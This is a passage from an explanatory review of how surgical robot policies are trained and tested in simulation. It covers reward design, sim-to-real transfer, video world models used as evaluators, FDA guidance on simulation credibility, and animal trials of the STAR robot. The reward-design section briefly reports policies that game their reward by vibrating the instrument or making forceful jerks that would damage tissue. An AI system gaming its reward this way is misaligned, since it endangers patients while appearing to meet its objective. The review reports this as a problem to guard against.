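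During training, the policy chooses its movements partly at random so that it tries variations. After a short run, the training program compares the reward that followed each movement with the reward the policy usually gets from the same state. The program then makes the movements that did better than usual more likely and the others less likely. Ou and colleagues use a common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one round, because some good results will be due to luck.

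Each round of training needs fresh attempts, so simulation speed matters. A graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of similar calculations at once, can run thousands of copies of a scene side by side. On a single NVIDIA RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, CRESSim-Neo ran 8,192 copies of a simple exercise, balancing a pole on a moving cart, at a total of 2.03 million steps a second. Its simulation of pushing a soft object ran about 230 times slower, at 8,860 steps a second, and adding copies beyond about 512 brought no further gain.

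Even the slower rate amounts to about 53,000 attempts an hour at a 20-second movement of 600 steps, roughly three times the number of recordings in ImitateCholec. However, Ou and colleagues measured only speed and did not test how well the trained policies performed or whether they would work on a real robot.

#### Writing the reward

The reward has to guide a policy that starts out moving at random and later needs to be accurate to a millimetre. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning*, trained a da Vinci research arm to follow a given path. The term with by far the largest weight in their reward is

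exp(−(*e*ₚ²/σₚ² + *e*ₒ²/σₒ²)),

where *e*ₚ is the distance between the instrument and its target position, and *e*ₒ is the error in its orientation. The term equals 1 when both errors are zero and falls towards 0 when either is large, so a perfect position can't make up for a wrong angle.

The σ values set how strict the reward is. At the first setting, a position error of 30 centimetres still gets about half the maximum reward if the orientation is right. A one-millimetre error barely reduces the reward, so training does not push the policy to become precise. At the last setting, a one-millimetre error gets half the maximum, but an untrained policy several centimetres away would score practically zero whatever it did, so it would have nothing to learn from. Yan and colleagues therefore tightened σ in eight stages.

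A badly written reward can lead a robot to learn dangerous behavior. Shahid and colleagues describe policies that collect reward by vibrating the instrument, and others that reach the target with forceful jerks that would damage tissue. Developers usually add a force penalty to the reward, but a large enough gain in speed can outweigh it. Constrained methods instead look for the highest reward among policies that keep expected harm below a fixed limit. The review found that fewer than 3% of applied studies used explicit safety constraints or formal verification. Such limits are also only as accurate as the simulated forces, and a simulator that shifts particles into place estimates force roughly at best.

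### How much is lost

Researchers seldom directly measure how much performance is lost outside simulation. Shahid and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of work on reinforcement learning for surgery never leaves simulation. They found only seven studies that compared performance in simulation with performance on a real robot. In those studies, success rates on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower.

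The gain came from steering a guidewire, a thin wire that doctors push through blood vessels, which succeeded 90% of the time in simulation and 100% on the physical set-up. The loss came from pulling back deformable tissue, where success fell from 100% to 50%. This fits the reviewers' expectation that the gap widens as the material gets softer. But there were only seven studies, covering different tasks on different robots, so the pattern could have other causes. Studies in which transfer failed completely may also be missing, because researchers rarely publish them.

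A policy can lose performance for three main reasons. The camera images look different, the real arm doesn't move exactly as commanded, and real tissue responds differently to the instrument. Most remedies deal with the images or the arm.

#### Varying the settings at random

The most common remedy, *domain randomisation*, changes simulator settings such as stiffness, friction, lighting and camera position for every attempt. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward averaged over many combinations of settings, rather than for just one. A policy that works for soft and stiff tissue, in bright and dim light, is more likely to work in a real operating theatre, where nobody knows these conditions exactly.

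Randomisation depends on real conditions falling within the range that the developers chose. A wider range makes this more likely, but it also makes the policy's task harder and may make the policy slow or overcautious. Giving the policy several past observations instead of one can partly avoid this trade-off, because it can infer which settings apply from how the scene has responded so far. Randomisation also can't prepare a policy for anything the simulator leaves out. For example, varying tissue stiffness doesn't prepare it for bleeding if the simulated tissue never bleeds.

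In one of the best results in Shahid and colleagues' review, policies that learned to cut rope or suture thread in randomised simulations succeeded in 90% to 97.5% of attempts on a real robot. Rope, however, is much more uniform than tissue.

#### Correcting the arm

The da Vinci's cables stretch and go slack, so its measured joint angles differ from the true ones. In simulation the measured angles are exact, so a policy trained there will rely on readings that are wrong on the real robot.

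Yan and colleagues dealt with this in two stages. First they trained a "teacher" policy by reinforcement learning with the exact joint angles, running 8,192 copies of the scene for about 40 hours. They then trained a "student" policy to copy the teacher using only information a real robot could supply, which was inaccurate joint readings and the positions of five points on the instrument in the camera image. In each simulated run, they added a fixed random error of up to 0.05 radians, about three degrees, to each joint reading. In a joint that swings the instrument, an error of 0.05 radians would put the tip 5 millimetres out of place if it were 10 centimetres from the pivot. The teacher's movements were correct for the true angles, so the student could reproduce them only by using the camera points to correct for the error.

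Real cable errors depend on the arm's posture and on how it has just moved, and errors in different joints tend to occur together. Yan and colleagues didn't model any of this because they expected a wide enough range of simple errors to cover the real ones.

In simulation the student stayed within about 1.2 millimetres of its path, compared with 0.6 for the teacher. The team then ran it on a real da Vinci research robot, where it had to place a peg on an upright stick, and reports that it was competitive with a conventional controller and with ACT. This shows that a policy can correct a faulty arm by watching the instrument. The test involved no tissue, however, and a person had to mark the five points by hand on the first video frame. Blood or smoke over those points would probably stop the correction from working.

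#### Removing what differs

Another remedy gives the policy an input that looks much the same in simulation and reality. A *mask* marks which pixels belong to the instrument or another object of interest, so that software can black out the rest. A depth image gives the distance to each point and leaves out colour and shine. The simulator can produce both exactly, but in the operating theatre they have to come from a depth camera or an image-recognition program trained on real pictures.

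Giving the policy masks as input moves the difficulty to the software that produces them. That software can learn from ordinary images, which are far easier to collect than recordings of robot movements. But if it loses track of the instrument behind a hand or a pool of blood, the policy gets a wrong mask. Developers often add errors to the masks during training to prepare the policy for this.

#### Adding some real data

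A little real data can correct the simulator or the policy. The tissue-pulling study in which success fell to 50% had already used real images to train a network that translated between simulated and real pictures, but it did not train the policy further on the robot. Because the translation made the pictures more alike, much of the remaining drop in success probably came from differences in how the tissue moved, although a poor translation could also have contributed.

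Real measurements can also improve the simulated physics. Shahid and colleagues describe a magnetic needle whose developers trained a simulator on data from the real device. A policy trained in this simulator had a third or less of the position error of a policy trained in an ordinary simulation. Another option is to mix easily collected practice data with realistic video, which raised SurgVIL's success on pig tissue. World models go further and learn the whole simulator from recordings, predicting video instead of calculating forces.

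### Three tasks in a live pig

A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), led by the computer scientist Qi Dou, has tested a simulator-trained robotic system in a living body. CUHK (2025) announced the result in August 2025, after *Science Robotics* had published the research. The team trained the system in SurRoL, a simulator it released for free in 2021. On the real robot, the system uses only images from the endoscope.

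CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* lists the system's four parts:

- **Visual parsing** identifies the objects in the endoscope images and estimates their depth. It uses large image models, so it doesn't depend on the look of the simulator.
- **The perceptual regressor** is a neural network that converts this information into physical quantities, presumably the positions of the target and the instrument.
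- **The policy** chooses movements from those quantities.
- **The visual servoing controller** is a conventional program that compares the instrument's position in the image with the intended one and keeps correcting the difference.

According to the team's code page, med-air's *SurRoL*, the regressor first learns from simulated scenes in which the right answers are already known. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy with the finished regressor in place, so the policy's practice includes the regressor's mistakes. Because the work is divided this way, the policy never has to interpret a raw image, and the controller can still correct the policy's mistakes.

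The team first tested the system on a da Vinci research robot, using game-like training exercises, and then on the Sentire, a surgical robot made by Cornerstone Robotics in Hong Kong. The Sentire tests used ex vivo pig stomach, with the arteries along its edge still in place, and a live pig of about 30 kilograms, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics Completes World's First Clinical Validation of Autonomous Surgery*. In the live pig, the robot picked up gauze, pulled back soft tissue and clipped a blood vessel while people supervised. "Clinical validation" in the headline refers to this animal test, and no patients took part.

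CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025) confirms that the policy had no extra real-world practice before these tests. Yip Hon-chi, the surgeon who led the animal work, says that performance stayed stable when the lighting and the look of the tissue changed. One would expect this stability from a system that converts images into positions before it chooses a movement.

The university and the manufacturer both announced a test on a single live animal, and neither gave the number of attempts or failures. The test shows that a policy trained in simulation can work in a living body, but the announcements don't include enough information to estimate how often it would fail. A robot that succeeded half the time could also produce a successful demonstration of each task.

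Dou and Yip present the system as a surgeon's "third hand" that takes over routine steps, a modest claim by the standards of the field. In Yicai Global's *AI Progress to Make Surgical Robots a Bigger Presence in Hospitals*, Dou describes autonomy over a single step as level 2 and says her next project aims for level 3, which she defines as long, multi-step tasks. By Yang and colleagues' definition, a level 3 robot would also have to propose a plan for the patient.

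### SimRetract

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Harvard Medical School, published SimRetract in October 2026. Unlike the Hong Kong announcements, it includes trial counts. Their robot assists in open surgery, in which the surgeon works through a large cut and an assistant holds the wound open with a metal tool called a retractor. The surgeon positions the retractor, and the robot grips its shaft and keeps it in place when the surgeon lets go. A poor grip can move the retractor and close part of the wound.

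The method is imitation learning, but a program supplies the demonstrations. It has access to the exact position of the simulated retractor, so it can calculate a suitable grip and a path to it. The simulator then checks whether the grip holds without moving the tool. Only about 6% of 216,000 possible grips passed. Wang and colleagues kept 500 demonstrations and added 1,000 recoveries, in which they knocked the simulated arm off its path and recorded the correction. They trained π0, the general-purpose model also used in the SutureBot tests, on these 1,500 recordings and no real ones.

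The policy receives a colour image and a depth image with everything except the retractor blacked out, along with the arm's joint positions and the direction the flat face of the shaft points. On the real robot, an image-recognition program finds the retractor from a written description.

Two surgeons each placed the retractor in 25 different positions in an artificial abdomen, and the robot tried once to grip it in each. It succeeded in 45 of the 50 trials, or 90%, compared with 94% in simulation. With 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. In 39 trials the wound also stayed open as the surgeon had left it.

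The team then removed one part of the design at a time, retrained the policy and repeated both tests:

| Version | Gripped in simulation | Gripped on the real robot | Wound stayed open (real robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No practice with missing images | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| No recovery demonstrations | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| No shaft direction | 84% | 76% | 58% |
| No straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |
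| Half the starting positions | 82% | 58% | 18% |
| No smoothing of the path | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| No instrument mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |

Without the mask, the success rate in simulation fell from 94% to 88%, a difference of three trials in 50, which could easily be chance. On the real robot it fell from 90% to 22%. The policy without a mask had learned from whole rendered scenes and could use any regularity in them. The simulated test had the same regularities, so the problem appeared only in a real room.

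The maskless version ranked third of the eight in simulation, although it was the worst on the real robot. The version without recovery demonstrations came last in simulation but third in real grips. Across all eight versions, the rank correlation between simulated and real grips is about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The simulated scores were all between 80% and 96%, so 50 trials could hardly have separated them. Small differences between good simulated scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing which policy to put on a robot.

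The simulator's test of success was also easier than the surgeons' test. It counted a grip if the retractor dropped less than 2 centimetres after release, whereas the surgeons also required the wound to stay open. Recovery demonstrations raised the success rate of real grips from 78% to 90%, but they more than doubled the share of trials in which the wound stayed open. A policy that had practised correcting its approach was probably better aligned when it closed the gripper.

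The robot did worse with retractors it wasn't trained on. It gripped a retractor with a similar flat shaft in 80% of trials and one with a round handle in 58%. It also has no system for detecting a collision and stopping, although it works next to the surgeon's hand.

### Can soft tissue be simulated well enough?

Shahid and colleagues regard the gap between simulated and real soft tissue as an unresolved problem of physics and biomechanics that better learning methods alone cannot fix. If they are right, a policy trained on simulated particles will be limited by how well the particles reproduce real tissue. SimRetract doesn't count against this view, because its simulator contains no deformable tissue. It represents the open wound only by the position of the retractor, and the real test used an artificial abdomen.

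The Hong Kong team's live-animal test is the better counterexample because it involved pulling back soft tissue in a pig. The team argues that its combination of image models, reinforcement learning and conventional control already transfers to several tasks without further training.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing tasks with different requirements. Picking up gauze or putting a clip at a chosen point depends mainly on knowing where things are, which image models and visual correction can supply. Cutting an inflamed gallbladder away from the liver depends on how the tissue stretches, tears and bleeds under the instrument, which simulators represent badly or not at all. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* likewise predicts that autonomy in keyhole surgery will arrive first in well-defined assisting tasks, such as holding the camera steady.

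Pulling back tissue falls between these cases. The robot has to find the right place to grip, a skill that transfers well from simulation, but it also has to pull hard enough to expose what lies behind without tearing anything. The evidence conflicts. One policy's success rate fell from 100% in simulation to 50% on a real robot, while the Hong Kong robot succeeded in a live pig an unreported number of times. Several dozen attempts in fresh tissue, with the force and any damage measured, would be better evidence than another demonstration.

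Developers can also redesign a task so that it depends less on tissue. Wang and colleagues had the surgeon decide how far to open the wound, which requires judgement about tissue, and the robot only hold the retractor there. This makes simulation useful sooner, but a surgeon is still needed at the table. In cutting tissue, robots have so far got further by learning from recordings of people's movements than by training in simulation. SRT-H learned from such recordings and clipped and cut real pig ducts and arteries, while the best simulator-trained cutting results in Shahid and colleagues' review are on rope and thread.

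## Can a simulator test a surgical robot as well as train it?

Developers already use simulators to decide which policies to test on a real robot. Yee and colleagues, for example, compared 31 designs in a simulator before operating on rabbits. Testing on hardware is slow because someone has to calibrate the arms and cameras, put the needle back by hand after every attempt, and run the attempts one after another. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* that tests on animal tissue also need ethics approval and insurance. Laboratories struggle to repeat each other's tests because no two cable-driven robots move alike. Simulated attempts can all start from the same image and run side by side, and they put no animal or patient at risk.

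Most studies of robot policies report only 20 to 40 real attempts, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. A robot that succeeded in all 40 could still fail about 7% of the time. Measuring how closely a policy's movements match recordings that it did not train on requires no attempts, but Nelson and colleagues consider it a poor guide to success. Small errors compound once the robot acts on its own, so developers have to run the policy, either on a real robot or in a simulator.

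### Running a policy inside predicted video

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how the picture changes when the instruments move, so it doesn't need settings for the stiffness and friction of every tissue, as a physics simulator does. Cosmos-Surg-dVRK is a world model of the da Vinci research robot. Zbinden and colleagues started with Cosmos, an NVIDIA model trained on large amounts of general video, and trained it further on surgical recordings with both video and instrument motion. Given one image and the next 12 movements, Cosmos-Surg-dVRK generates the next 12 images, or about 1.2 seconds of video. It starts each clip as random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the image and the movements.

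A test runs as a loop:

1. The researchers supply one real image, such as a needle lying on a suture pad.
2. The policy receives the image and proposes its next movements.
3. The world model turns the first 12 movements into 12 images.
4. The policy receives the last of these images as if it came from the endoscope, and the loop repeats until time runs out.

Simulating a one-minute task in Cosmos-Surg-dVRK takes 50 rounds, each starting from the last image of the round before. Errors in the images therefore accumulate, much as the policy's own errors do, and *RoboWorld* (2026) warns that over long runs these errors can bias a policy's score. Because each round starts from a single image, a thread hidden behind an instrument in that image may reappear in a different shape. The model also predicts only images, so a test in it may show tissue tearing but can't measure how hard the instrument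 pulled.

Zbinden and colleagues trained a classifier to detect whether each video shows a success, using 2,310 short clips that they had labelled by hand. It labels each stretch of video as task complete, physically impossible (such as a gripper passing through an object), or neither. An attempt counts as a success only if the task is completed before anything impossible happens, so a glitch in the world model counts against the policy. The classifier agreed with the human raters about as well as the two raters agreed with each other, at 0.84 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement.

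### How well simulated scores match real ones

Zbinden and colleagues compared six policies: π0 and two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T, each after half and after all of its training. On the real robot, every policy made ten attempts at each of four parts of a stitch: picking up the needle, handing it from one instrument to the other, driving it through the pad and tying the knot. The team then generated three simulated attempts from the first image of each real one, for a total of 240 real attempts and 720 generated videos.

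The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.72 when people scored the videos and 0.76 when the classifier did. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation, and 0 would mean none. At 0.76, the simulated rates account for slightly more than half of the variation in the real ones. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the real tests, because a policy with a true success rate of 70% will usually succeed in five to nine out of ten trials.

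Combining four tasks can also raise the correlation, because a simulator that reproduced only the difference between easy and hard tasks would correlate fairly well without distinguishing good policies from bad ones. Within single tasks, using the classifier, the correlations were between 0.64 and 0.73. Each is based on six policies, and with six points a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. All four were positive, which is encouraging, but none is firm evidence by itself.

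The simulated success rates were also too high, by 14 percentage points with human scoring and 15 with the classifier. Some generated videos showed a needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it. The opposite error, a needle dropping out of a good grip, was less common. Zbinden and colleagues had added recordings of failed attempts to the training data to reduce this overestimate. A version trained without those recordings overestimated success by 32.5 points, although its ranking of the policies worsened much less.

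They also tried a few steps of gallbladder surgery with SRT-H. The simulator generates only the endoscope's view, so they had to use a weaker version of the policy that works without wrist cameras. Over nine attempts at clipping or cutting, it succeeded eight times in simulation and seven times on real pig tissue. In the failures in the generated videos, the scissors sometimes missed the duct or cut the wrong tube, so the simulator can at least produce dangerous mistakes. But seven successes in nine attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 97%, so the close match is only weak evidence that the simulator predicts real performance.

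#### More robots and real tissue

Nelson and colleagues extended the method to nine types of robot by training a model called Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator on Open-H-Embodiment. To check it, they replayed recorded movements for 72 frames, about seven seconds, and compared each generated image with the real one. For practice exercises, the generated images stayed close to the real ones and errors grew slowly. Errors were larger and varied more between runs for scenes with real tissue, which came from human operations, cadavers and animal organs. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to changing light, reflections, instruments that block the view and anatomy that changes shape.

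A small average error in the generated images wouldn't prove that the simulation is good enough. In an image of 512 by 288 pixels, a thread two pixels wide and 100 pixels long covers about one pixel in 700, so the model could draw it in the wrong place and hardly change the average error. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture whether the instruments are in the right position or whether the tissue responds plausibly to them.

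For *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?* (2025), four surgeons rated surgical clips from Veo-3, a general video generator with no extra training on surgery. They found the clips looked convincing but got wrong how the instruments worked, how the tissue reacted and what the surgeon was trying to do. One possible remedy is to calculate the instruments' movement separately. The method in *SurgCast* (2026) first predicts a skeleton of points on the instruments from the commanded movements, then generates video to match, which kept the instruments more consistent.

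#### A faster simulator that ranked worse

Removing noise in many small steps is slow. Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams*, trained a version that needs two steps instead of 35. It generates about 160 images a second on a single workstation graphics card. Each image represents a tenth of a second, so a one-minute attempt takes about four seconds to simulate, not counting the policy's computing time. People can also operate in the simulated scene live, from a headset or the console of a Versius robot.

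The team tested the faster simulator on the same four tasks, with the same half-trained and fully trained versions of π0 and the two GR00T models. The table compares its results with those of the slower simulator, both scored by a classifier. The ranking error measures the real difference in success between policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order.

| | Cosmos-Surg-dVRK | Cosmos-H-Dreams |
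|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all tasks together | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Picking up the needle | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Driving the needle through | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Handing the needle over | 0.66 | −0.39 |
| Tying the knot | 0.73 | −0.24 |
| Average ranking error | 10 points | 23 points |
| Average error in success rate | 15 points too high | 12 points too low |

The overall correlations are similar, but on two of the four tasks, both involving thin objects that overlap, the policies that did better on the real robot tended to do worse in the fast simulator. In knot tying, for example, the fast simulator sometimes generates a made-up shape for the thread where it crosses itself. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues conclude that the fast simulator can't yet replace the slower one for fine two-handed work.

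The success rate was also too high in one simulator and too low in the other, although NVIDIA built both from the same family of video models and trained them on the same suturing recordings. A correction calculated for one would therefore increase the other's error.

### Ranking policies and measuring risk

Suppose that two policies fail in 1% and 3% of real operations, but in 10% and 20% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks them correctly, so a developer could use it to pick the better policy. But a hospital using it to estimate how many patients would be harmed would get the wrong answer, because the simulated rates predict 100 and 200 failures in 1,000 operations, while the real figures are about 10 and 30.

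No simple correction fixes this. Subtracting 9 points and dividing by ten both make the first rate right, but the first method puts the second rate at 11% and the other puts it at 2%. Only real trials could show which correction to use. A high correlation between simulated and real failure rates doesn't rule out the problem either. A simulator that halved every failure rate would correlate perfectly with reality, yet make every robot look twice as safe as it is.

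Running more simulated attempts reduces random error but not bias. Cosmos-H-Dreams could generate 3,000 one-minute attempts in a little over three hours. If none failed, this result would rule out a one-in-1,000 failure rate in the simulator but not in patients.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the same pattern outside surgery. The team tested eight policies on a two-armed robot that handled everyday objects, and checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials, far more than in any surgical study. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

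Ranking versions of a robot by their simulated scores becomes less reliable when the scores are close, as Wang and colleagues found with their retractor robot. Scores are often close near the end of a project, when several versions do well in simulation.

#### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Badithela and colleagues offer a way to get a trustworthy success rate from a biased simulator. They run many simulated attempts and repeat a random few of them on the real robot under matching conditions. The estimate is

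real success ≈ average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) over the matched pairs.

For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 85% of 1,000 simulated attempts, and researchers repeat 50 of the starting conditions on the robot. If the policy succeeds in 84% of those 50 in simulation and 70% on the robot, the correction is −14 points and the estimate is 71%. The method also gives a range of uncertainty that stays valid however poor the simulator is, although a poor simulator makes the range wider. In object-handling tests with a physics simulator, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%.

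That saving is modest, and it disappears when failures are rare. For the policy that fails in 1% of real operations and 10% of simulated ones, the two results would disagree in 9% of pairs even if the simulator reproduced every real failure. The variance of the difference is 0.09 × 0.91, or about 0.082, while the variance of the real results alone is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0099. In its basic form, the method would therefore need about eight times as many real trials as testing the robot without a simulator. Simulation saves the most effort while policies still fail often, before anyone would consider using them on a patient.

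### Failures missing from the recordings

Some failures cannot occur in the simulator. When a clip slips off an artery in a patient, blood quickly covers the scene. A world model instead generates what usually followed similar images in its training recordings. If no clip slipped in those recordings, or if clips slipped only on organs from dead pigs, which do not bleed, the most likely continuation is a clean, dry scene. The classifier might then count the attempt as a success. Even a million generated attempts without a bleed would therefore be no evidence that the robot avoids causing one.

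Rare events are often missing from collections of recordings. If a certain kind of bleed happens in one operation in 1,000, a collection of 500 operations has a 61% chance of containing none. Even one example would probably not be enough for a network to learn how the blood spreads. The 16,506 gallbladder recordings behind Cosmos-Surg-dVRK include successes and recoveries but no failures.

Nelson and colleagues want future collections to deliberately include failures. This is easy on a suture pad, where a person can drop a needle on purpose. Nobody can stage a torn artery in a patient, and dead organs don't bleed, so realistic recordings of bleeding would have to come from accidents in human surgery or from live animals.

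Editing the starting image makes it possible to test some dangers that nobody has recorded. Choromanski and colleagues used image-editing software to add hazards to ordinary scenes and ran a policy in the resulting video. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The team then set up both scenes with real props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

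This is the best evidence that a world model can reveal a danger before anyone encounters it on a physical robot. In both cases, however, the hazard was visible in the first image, and the underlying video model had learned from a vast range of everyday footage. A bleed, by contrast, starts partway through a task, and what happens next depends on how damaged tissue behaves, which the surgical recordings rarely show. Physics simulators have a related weakness, because they often leave out bleeding.

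### What regulators ask of a simulation

Developers can use any simulator to choose between policies, but regulators must find a simulation credible before accepting it as evidence that a device is safe. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) explains what the agency expects. It builds on V&V 40, a 2018 verification and validation standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that the results match the real world.

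Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist who presented the guidance in a webinar of the same title, describes a nine-step process. Applied to a robot that clips the cystic duct, it would work roughly as follows:

- **Steps 1 to 3** define the use and its risk. "Is the device safe?" is too broad a question, but "does the robot place a clip fully across ducts of this width?" would do. The maker then describes what the simulation contributes to the answer, along with any bench, animal or clinical tests, and judges how much harm a wrong answer could cause.
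- **Steps 4 to 6** plan the evidence. The maker might compare the simulation with bench tests on one sample, on several, or on enough for a statistical conclusion. Higher risk calls for a more demanding choice. The maker also explains in advance why the planned evidence would be enough, and can show the FDA the plan.
- **Steps 7 to 9** carry out the plan, judge whether the results were good enough and report them.

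A simulator's credibility depends on what it is used for. It might be credible for choosing which of two clipping policies goes on to animal tests, where a wrong choice would mostly waste time, but not for replacing those tests.

The guidance covers models built on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes standalone models that learn from data. Surgical world models are therefore excluded, and a company submitting results from one would have no agreed standard to follow. Much of the process would still make sense for them, but part of verification would not, because a world model has no physical equations to check. The guidance partly covers systems that combine the two kinds of model. Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA Made Simulation Admissible. The Hard Part Is Whose Simulation Counts* (2026) gives the example of adsilico, a British company that generates virtual hearts with AI and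 then uses physics to simulate implants inside them. The guidance applies to the implant simulation but not to the generated hearts.

According to the same article, an FDA rule of September 2026 that recognises computer models as an alternative to animal tests covers only drugs and biological products. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked the agency to address simulation in its new draft guidance on surgical robots. The agency wants to finish that guidance within its 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

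#### A trial without patients

In an *in silico* trial, researchers simulate a device on a group of virtual patients. Pathmanathan's example is VICTRE, a project by FDA scientists that compared ordinary flat mammograms with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture of the breast. Aldo Badano and colleagues, who published the result in 2018, generated nearly 3,000 artificial breasts, placed signs of cancer in some of them and simulated both machines. A program looked for the cancers in place of radiologists.

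The researchers then compared the simulated trial with a trial of the two methods in real women. Both trials found that tomosynthesis was better at showing masses. The simulated trial also gave it a small advantage for calcifications, the tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. In the human trial it did slightly worse on these, but the difference was small enough to be chance, so it is unclear whether the simulation was wrong about them. The researchers could make this comparison only because someone had already run the human trial.

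VICTRE also simulated something easier than surgery, because physicists understand well how X-rays pass through still tissue. An equivalent trial of a surgical policy would have to simulate how tissue stretches, tears and bleeds in response to each of the robot's movements, in virtual patients whose anatomy varies as much as real patients' does.

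## What have animal trials shown, and what can they not show?

Live animals bleed, breathe and swell, so operating on an anaesthetised pig or rabbit is the hardest test a surgical robot can take before it operates on patients. Since 2016, robots have sewn bowel, clipped a vessel and cut off appendixes in live animals, with varying amounts of human help. The best-documented trials each tested the robot on no more than four animals, which is enough to show that a robot can do a task in a living body, but not how often it would fail.

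### Sewing bowel in live pigs

The best-known trials are those of the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR). Azad Shademan and colleagues at Children's National, a hospital in Washington, reported its tests in living pigs in *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016). The robot joined two open ends of bowel, a procedure called anastomosis. Surgeons do this after removing a diseased section, and leaks from the joint can be dangerous. Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016) reports complications such as leakage in nearly 20% of colorectal operations.

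STAR's engineers wrote the suturing technique into its software, based on what surgeons agreed was best, rather than having the robot learn from recordings. A person first attached fluorescent markers to the bowel. One camera followed the markers in near-infrared light, while another measured the shape of the tissue in three dimensions. The robot planned a line of stitches between the markers and adjusted the plan as the tissue moved. During the suturing, the bowel lay outside the pig's body, where the team could hold it steady.

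Children's National's *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible* reports that all four pigs the robot operated on survived without complications. The robot spaced its stitches more evenly than experienced surgeons did, and its seams withstood more pressure before leaking, nearly twice as much as hand-sewn ones according to Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine*. But the robot was much slower, taking 35 minutes in its fastest run, while the surgeon who did the same operation in a live pig took eight.

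Outside experts were impressed but cautious. In *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, Blake Hannaford, a surgical roboticist at the University of Washington, told Strickland that people had placed the markers and that surgeons often join bowel with staplers, which take seconds. Strickland also reports that the researchers helped the robot in about 40% of its trials. The later paper on the robot's successor says that STAR placed 57.8% of its stitches without adjustment, which is probably the basis for Strickland's figure.

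#### Moving the robot inside the abdomen

That successor worked through small incisions. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) hung the cut bowel on threads inside the pig's abdomen, so that it moved with every breath. A neural network tracked the markers and detected the pause at the end of each breath. The bowel then stays still for about 1.1 seconds, and the needle takes half a second to pass through it.

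STAR proposed two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners, and the operator chose between them. After each stitch it checked the markers again and recommended a new plan if any had moved more than 3 millimetres. Yang and colleagues' definition of level 3 autonomy includes proposing plans for a person to approve, although STAR planned only a row of stitches.

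Saeidi and colleagues tested the robot on artificial bowel and then in four live pigs, so their results show how much harder the task is in a living body. The robot placed 98 of 118 stitches (83%) correctly at the first attempt on artificial bowel, but 57 of 86 (66%) in the pigs, even though the operator now approved each firing of the needle. The share of stitches that a person had to correct doubled, from 17% to 34%.

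The team blames conditions that the artificial bowel did not reproduce. The pigs varied in size, which affected where the instruments should enter. The skin gave way under the threads, gas leaked from the abdomen, and some of the bowel swelled until it no longer fitted into the jaws of the suturing tool. The tool also bent where it pressed against its entry port. Breathing was not the main reason, because the network recognised pauses in breathing almost as well in the pigs (90%) as in the laboratory (92%).

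The evidence comparing the robot with surgeons is much stronger for artificial bowel than for pigs. On artificial bowel, four surgeons each did the task with hand-held keyhole instruments and with a da Vinci, and the robot spaced its stitches more evenly than the surgeons did with either. In live animals, the only comparison was with one pig, on which a surgeon used hand-held instruments. The surgeon placed 12 of 21 stitches correctly first time and finished in 26 minutes, while the robot averaged 62 minutes. Saeidi and colleagues used only one pig for this comparison to limit the number of animals, and they did not include a da Vinci because the hospital reserved its da Vinci for patients.

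After a week the team killed the pigs and examined the joints. Under the microscope, the robot's joints had healed about as well as the surgeon's. The team then raised the pressure inside each joint, stopping at 1.2 pounds per square inch to keep the tissue intact for examination. The surgeon's joint and two of the robot's held at that pressure, but the robot's other two failed at 0.12 and 0.23 pounds per square inch.

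Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joints. The evidence for this is weak, because two of the robot's four joints failed early, and one control animal can't show whether a surgeon's joints would have varied as much. The two pigs with weak joints gained weight during the week while the other two lost some, so the animals' condition alone would not have revealed the weak joints.

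Peter Kim, the surgeon who led the 2016 work, thought some of the technology could reach patients within two years. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, still describes STAR as the most advanced preclinical example.

### A learned policy in live rabbits

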